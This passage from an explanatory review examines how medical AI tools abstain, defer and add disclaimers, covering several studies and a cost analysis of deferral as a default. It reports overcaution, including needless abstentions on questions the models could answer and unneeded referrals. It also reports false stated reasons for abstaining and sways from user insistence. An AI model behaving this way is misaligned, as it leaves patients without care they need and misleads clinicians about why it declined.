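In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied the options in medical questions more systematically. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and JAMA Clinical Challenges (difficult real cases published in a medical journal). The open models answered 1,200 questions from each source and the OpenAI models answered 400.

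More wrong options made the correct one harder to identify. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points when the number of wrong options rose from one to two, and by another 4 when it rose to three.

The researchers then replaced the correct option with "None of the above". On the journal cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Several models chose it less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Each extra wrong option also reduced GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as much as it reduced its accuracy.

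Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it generally grows with model size. (Their discussion also gives GPT-5.2 the lowest abstention rate of all the models, which contradicts their results for GPT-4o.)

When the abstention option was renamed, GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the same journal cases fell from about 50% with "None of the above" to 25% with "I don't know" and 20% with "I need assistance". A hospital could therefore get very different deferral rates from the same model just by renaming the option.

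The three labels don't mean exactly the same thing. If a model has correctly identified that the right drug is missing from the list, "None of the above" is true and "I don't know" is false. That could explain why it avoids "I don't know", but it doesn't justify choosing a wrong drug instead.

The researchers also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, telling the models to choose "I don't know" when they weren't certain enough to decide. The table shows the average choices of the 17 models, with the first column calculated as the remainder.

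| Source of questions | "None of the above" (correct) | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| MedQA | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenges | 24% | 5% | 71% |

According to the paper's abstract, merely including "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but the detailed results are mixed. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, wrong answers fell by 2 percentage points on MedQA and rose by 3 on the journal cases. With step-by-step reasoning, they rose by 7 on MedQA and fell by 6 on the journal cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 3 points is only 12 of 400 questions.

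Like the test by Handler and colleagues, CLEAR removes the right answer instead of a fact about the patient, so it can't show whether a model would notice a missing kidney result.

### Rewording the case

If a tool defers because of the data, rewording the question should not change its decision. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that abstention rates on non-medical questions changed greatly even when the evidence stayed the same. When an earlier assistant message confidently stated a claim, a Gemma model abstained 31.9 percentage points less often. When the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The scoring may explain part of that increase, because it counted a failure to confirm the user's claim as an abstention.

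A clinician who writes "I'm sure this is just a virus" might change a tool's behaviour in a similar way. A hospital could test the tool on 100 open cases, each with and without that sentence. If deferrals drop from 80 to 45 when the sentence is included, adding it reduced deferrals by 35 without supplying any missing data.

Models' replies also depend on who is asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 mental health cases in the words of a clinician, a relative and the patient. They asked 41 models what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder. Lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, appeared in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to relatives and 18% of replies to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could evidently recommend the drug to patients, but often did not when the question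 was more general.

Some of that caution may be justified, because the clinician's version gives the diagnosis, while the patient's version describes symptoms that nobody has assessed. A better-controlled test would state in all three versions that a doctor had confirmed the diagnosis.

A tool might also defer more often because a prompt looks like an exam. A hospital can check this by putting the test cases among routine requests in its ordinary record software, without showing the replies to clinicians. If the tool defers on 40% of the cases in exam format and 15% in the ordinary format, the exam result is a poor guide to how often it will defer on the ward.

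### Does uncertainty drive the decision?

There is some evidence that language models abstain when their confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions and recorded the probability of each chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The model's confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or its topic and wording. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

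The researchers also changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence while the model processed a question. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

This second experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Kumaran and colleagues found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over the abstention option with those where it did so only slightly. The pattern may therefore represent the choice to abstain as well as confidence.

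The prompt also had a large influence. In it, the researchers warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and advised that "It's better to be safe than sorry", though every question had a correct answer. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was only slightly higher, at 69.1%. Assuming its correctness on those questions had not changed, about 337 of its abstentions, roughly 60%, were on questions it had previously got right. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

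A deferral can come from real uncertainty and still be unnecessary. No question was missing patient information, so the experiment can't show whether a missing kidney result would have lowered the models' confidence.

### Checking the stated reason

A tool often gives a reason for deferring, but the reason can be false. Ling and colleagues asked the models to choose between only two explanations for abstaining, that they were incapable or that the problem was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation 94.6% to 100% of the time, although every problem had an answer.

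A model's stated reason for abstaining may also depend on how the model was trained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. Most explanations from models trained with low penalties suggested that the model could solve the problem given more time, while models trained with a high penalty more often described the problem as truly difficult. The explanations looked similar whether an abstention had prevented an error or was needless, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that deferring was right.

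A specific reason for deferring is easier to check than general hedging. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a labelling rule that excludes such hedging and counts a sentence only if it states that some information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores whether a model detected the missing condition separately from whether it abstained, since a model can do either without the other.

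The reason a clinical tool gives for deferring should also name the right fact. Suppose a researcher removes the kidney result from 100 cases that depend on it, and the tool defers all of them. Its output names the kidney result in 60 cases, requests "more clinical information" in 25, and names something already in the record in 15. Only the 60 replies that name the kidney result support the claim that the tool detected the missing result.

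The researcher can then supply the kidney result in those 60 cases. If the tool answers 54 of them, its stated reason for deferring was probably the real one. If it answers only 10 and gives a new reason for deferring the other 50, it would probably have deferred regardless of what the record contained.

### Why a disclaimer is not a deferral

A disclaimer is a statement about the tool's limits, such as "I am not a doctor". A referral is advice to see a professional. If a tool recommends the usual dose of amoxicillin and adds either one, it has still answered. If a tool answers for all 100 patients and is wrong for 10 of them, adding a disclaimer to every reply leaves its coverage at 100% and its selective error at 10%.

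Published rates of disclaimers vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded advice to see a doctor. These statements appeared in 26.3% of answers to 500 medical questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

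For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse.

Flathers and colleagues measured referrals and disclaimers separately in newer models and found referrals in 85% of replies and disclaimers in 11%. The referral rate is probably somewhat too high, because human coders found referrals in only 74% of a sample in which the automated judge found them in 85%. The average reply also named 14 treatments or other resources, so most of these models were plainly answering.

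Disclaimers seem to depend heavily on the topic. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions. Missing facts, such as kidney function or other medicines, matter a great deal for drug questions, so the pattern looks more like trained hedging than a response to missing data.

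Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist sort the 227 questions into low, intermediate and high urgency. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. This is some evidence that the models escalate appropriately, though the study did not assess whether their medical advice was correct.

The counts for GPT-4o are less reassuring. It gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them to low-urgency patients, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get one, though some of them may have needed timely rather than immediate care. It also told at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency patients to see a professional when online advice would have been enough at first. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o rated the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately well with those of doctors.

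Chatbots sometimes fail to refer patients who need an examination or advanced evaluation. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* assessed 40 replies from each of four chatbots. This failure contributed to safety concerns in 2 replies from ChatGPT, 5 from Claude, 15 from Gemini and 16 from Copilot.

A request for a specific fact is better evidence that a model has detected a gap in the record, unless it makes such requests routinely. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, 97.89% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies included a request for more context, such as the child's pain level, so a single request reveals little about any particular record.

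A disclaimer can still help if it leads a patient to check the answer. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional, and another that suggests disclaimers alone have little effect.

### Is deferral a safe default?

In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) argues that evaluators should not automatically score refusal as failure. Lesaca compares refusal to the restraint that doctors learn, and recommends checking whether the case lacked information, whether the tool identified the gap and whether it redirected the patient safely.

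The best argument for deferring by default is that a needless deferral is easier to correct than a wrong answer, which can enter the record and change a patient's treatment before anyone notices. After a deferral, a clinician knows immediately that the case needs a decision and remains in charge of it.

This argument is particularly strong when nobody knows how accurate the tool is on incomplete records. Suppose its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 98%, with the earlier harm scores of 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for a deferral. Answering then causes an average harm of between 0.4 and 6. Deferring when the tool should have answered adds at most 0.6 to the average harm, while answering when it should have deferred can add as much as 5.

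But if delay is dangerous and deferral has a score of 5, the same calculation favours answering, because deferring could add 4.6 to the harm and answering could add at most 1. Deferral is therefore a safe default only if someone competent takes over quickly. When nobody does, the patient may miss a treatment or test, the kind of omission that caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM. This failure is hard to detect because the log contains no wrong answer, only a deferral that looks cautious.

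Deferral can also give buyers false reassurance. Lesaca reports that UpToDate Expert AI, a specialized clinical tool, declined to answer 19% of real clinical questions in a study published in *Nature Medicine*, far more than general-purpose models did. Those refusals could reflect good judgment, but the hypothetical tool B deferred at random and had a similar rate.

A high refusal rate also does not mean that the remaining answers are better. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that UpToDate Expert AI and another clinical tool, OpenEvidence, did worse than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on several medical benchmarks in that study. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in an earlier preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, that people often present such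 tools as safer, although independent researchers rarely test them.

The right default differs by task:

| Task when important data are missing | Reasonable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine prescription with a pharmacist available | Defer and name the missing fact | A few minutes' delay does little harm |
| Screening scan with a radiologist available | Defer | A specialist can read it before anyone tells the patient that it is clear |
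| Possible stroke or sepsis | Escalate at once and state what is uncertain | Waiting for complete data can cause serious harm |
| Patient at home with no clinician involved | Ask, then state how soon and where to get care | If the tool only defers, the case may reach nobody |

Good advice may not be enough for a patient at home. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with a language model or with other sources of information. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the models assessed the scenarios accurately on their own, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the control group. Developers therefore have to test both whether the tool was right to defer and whether patients understand the deferral message and get care in time.
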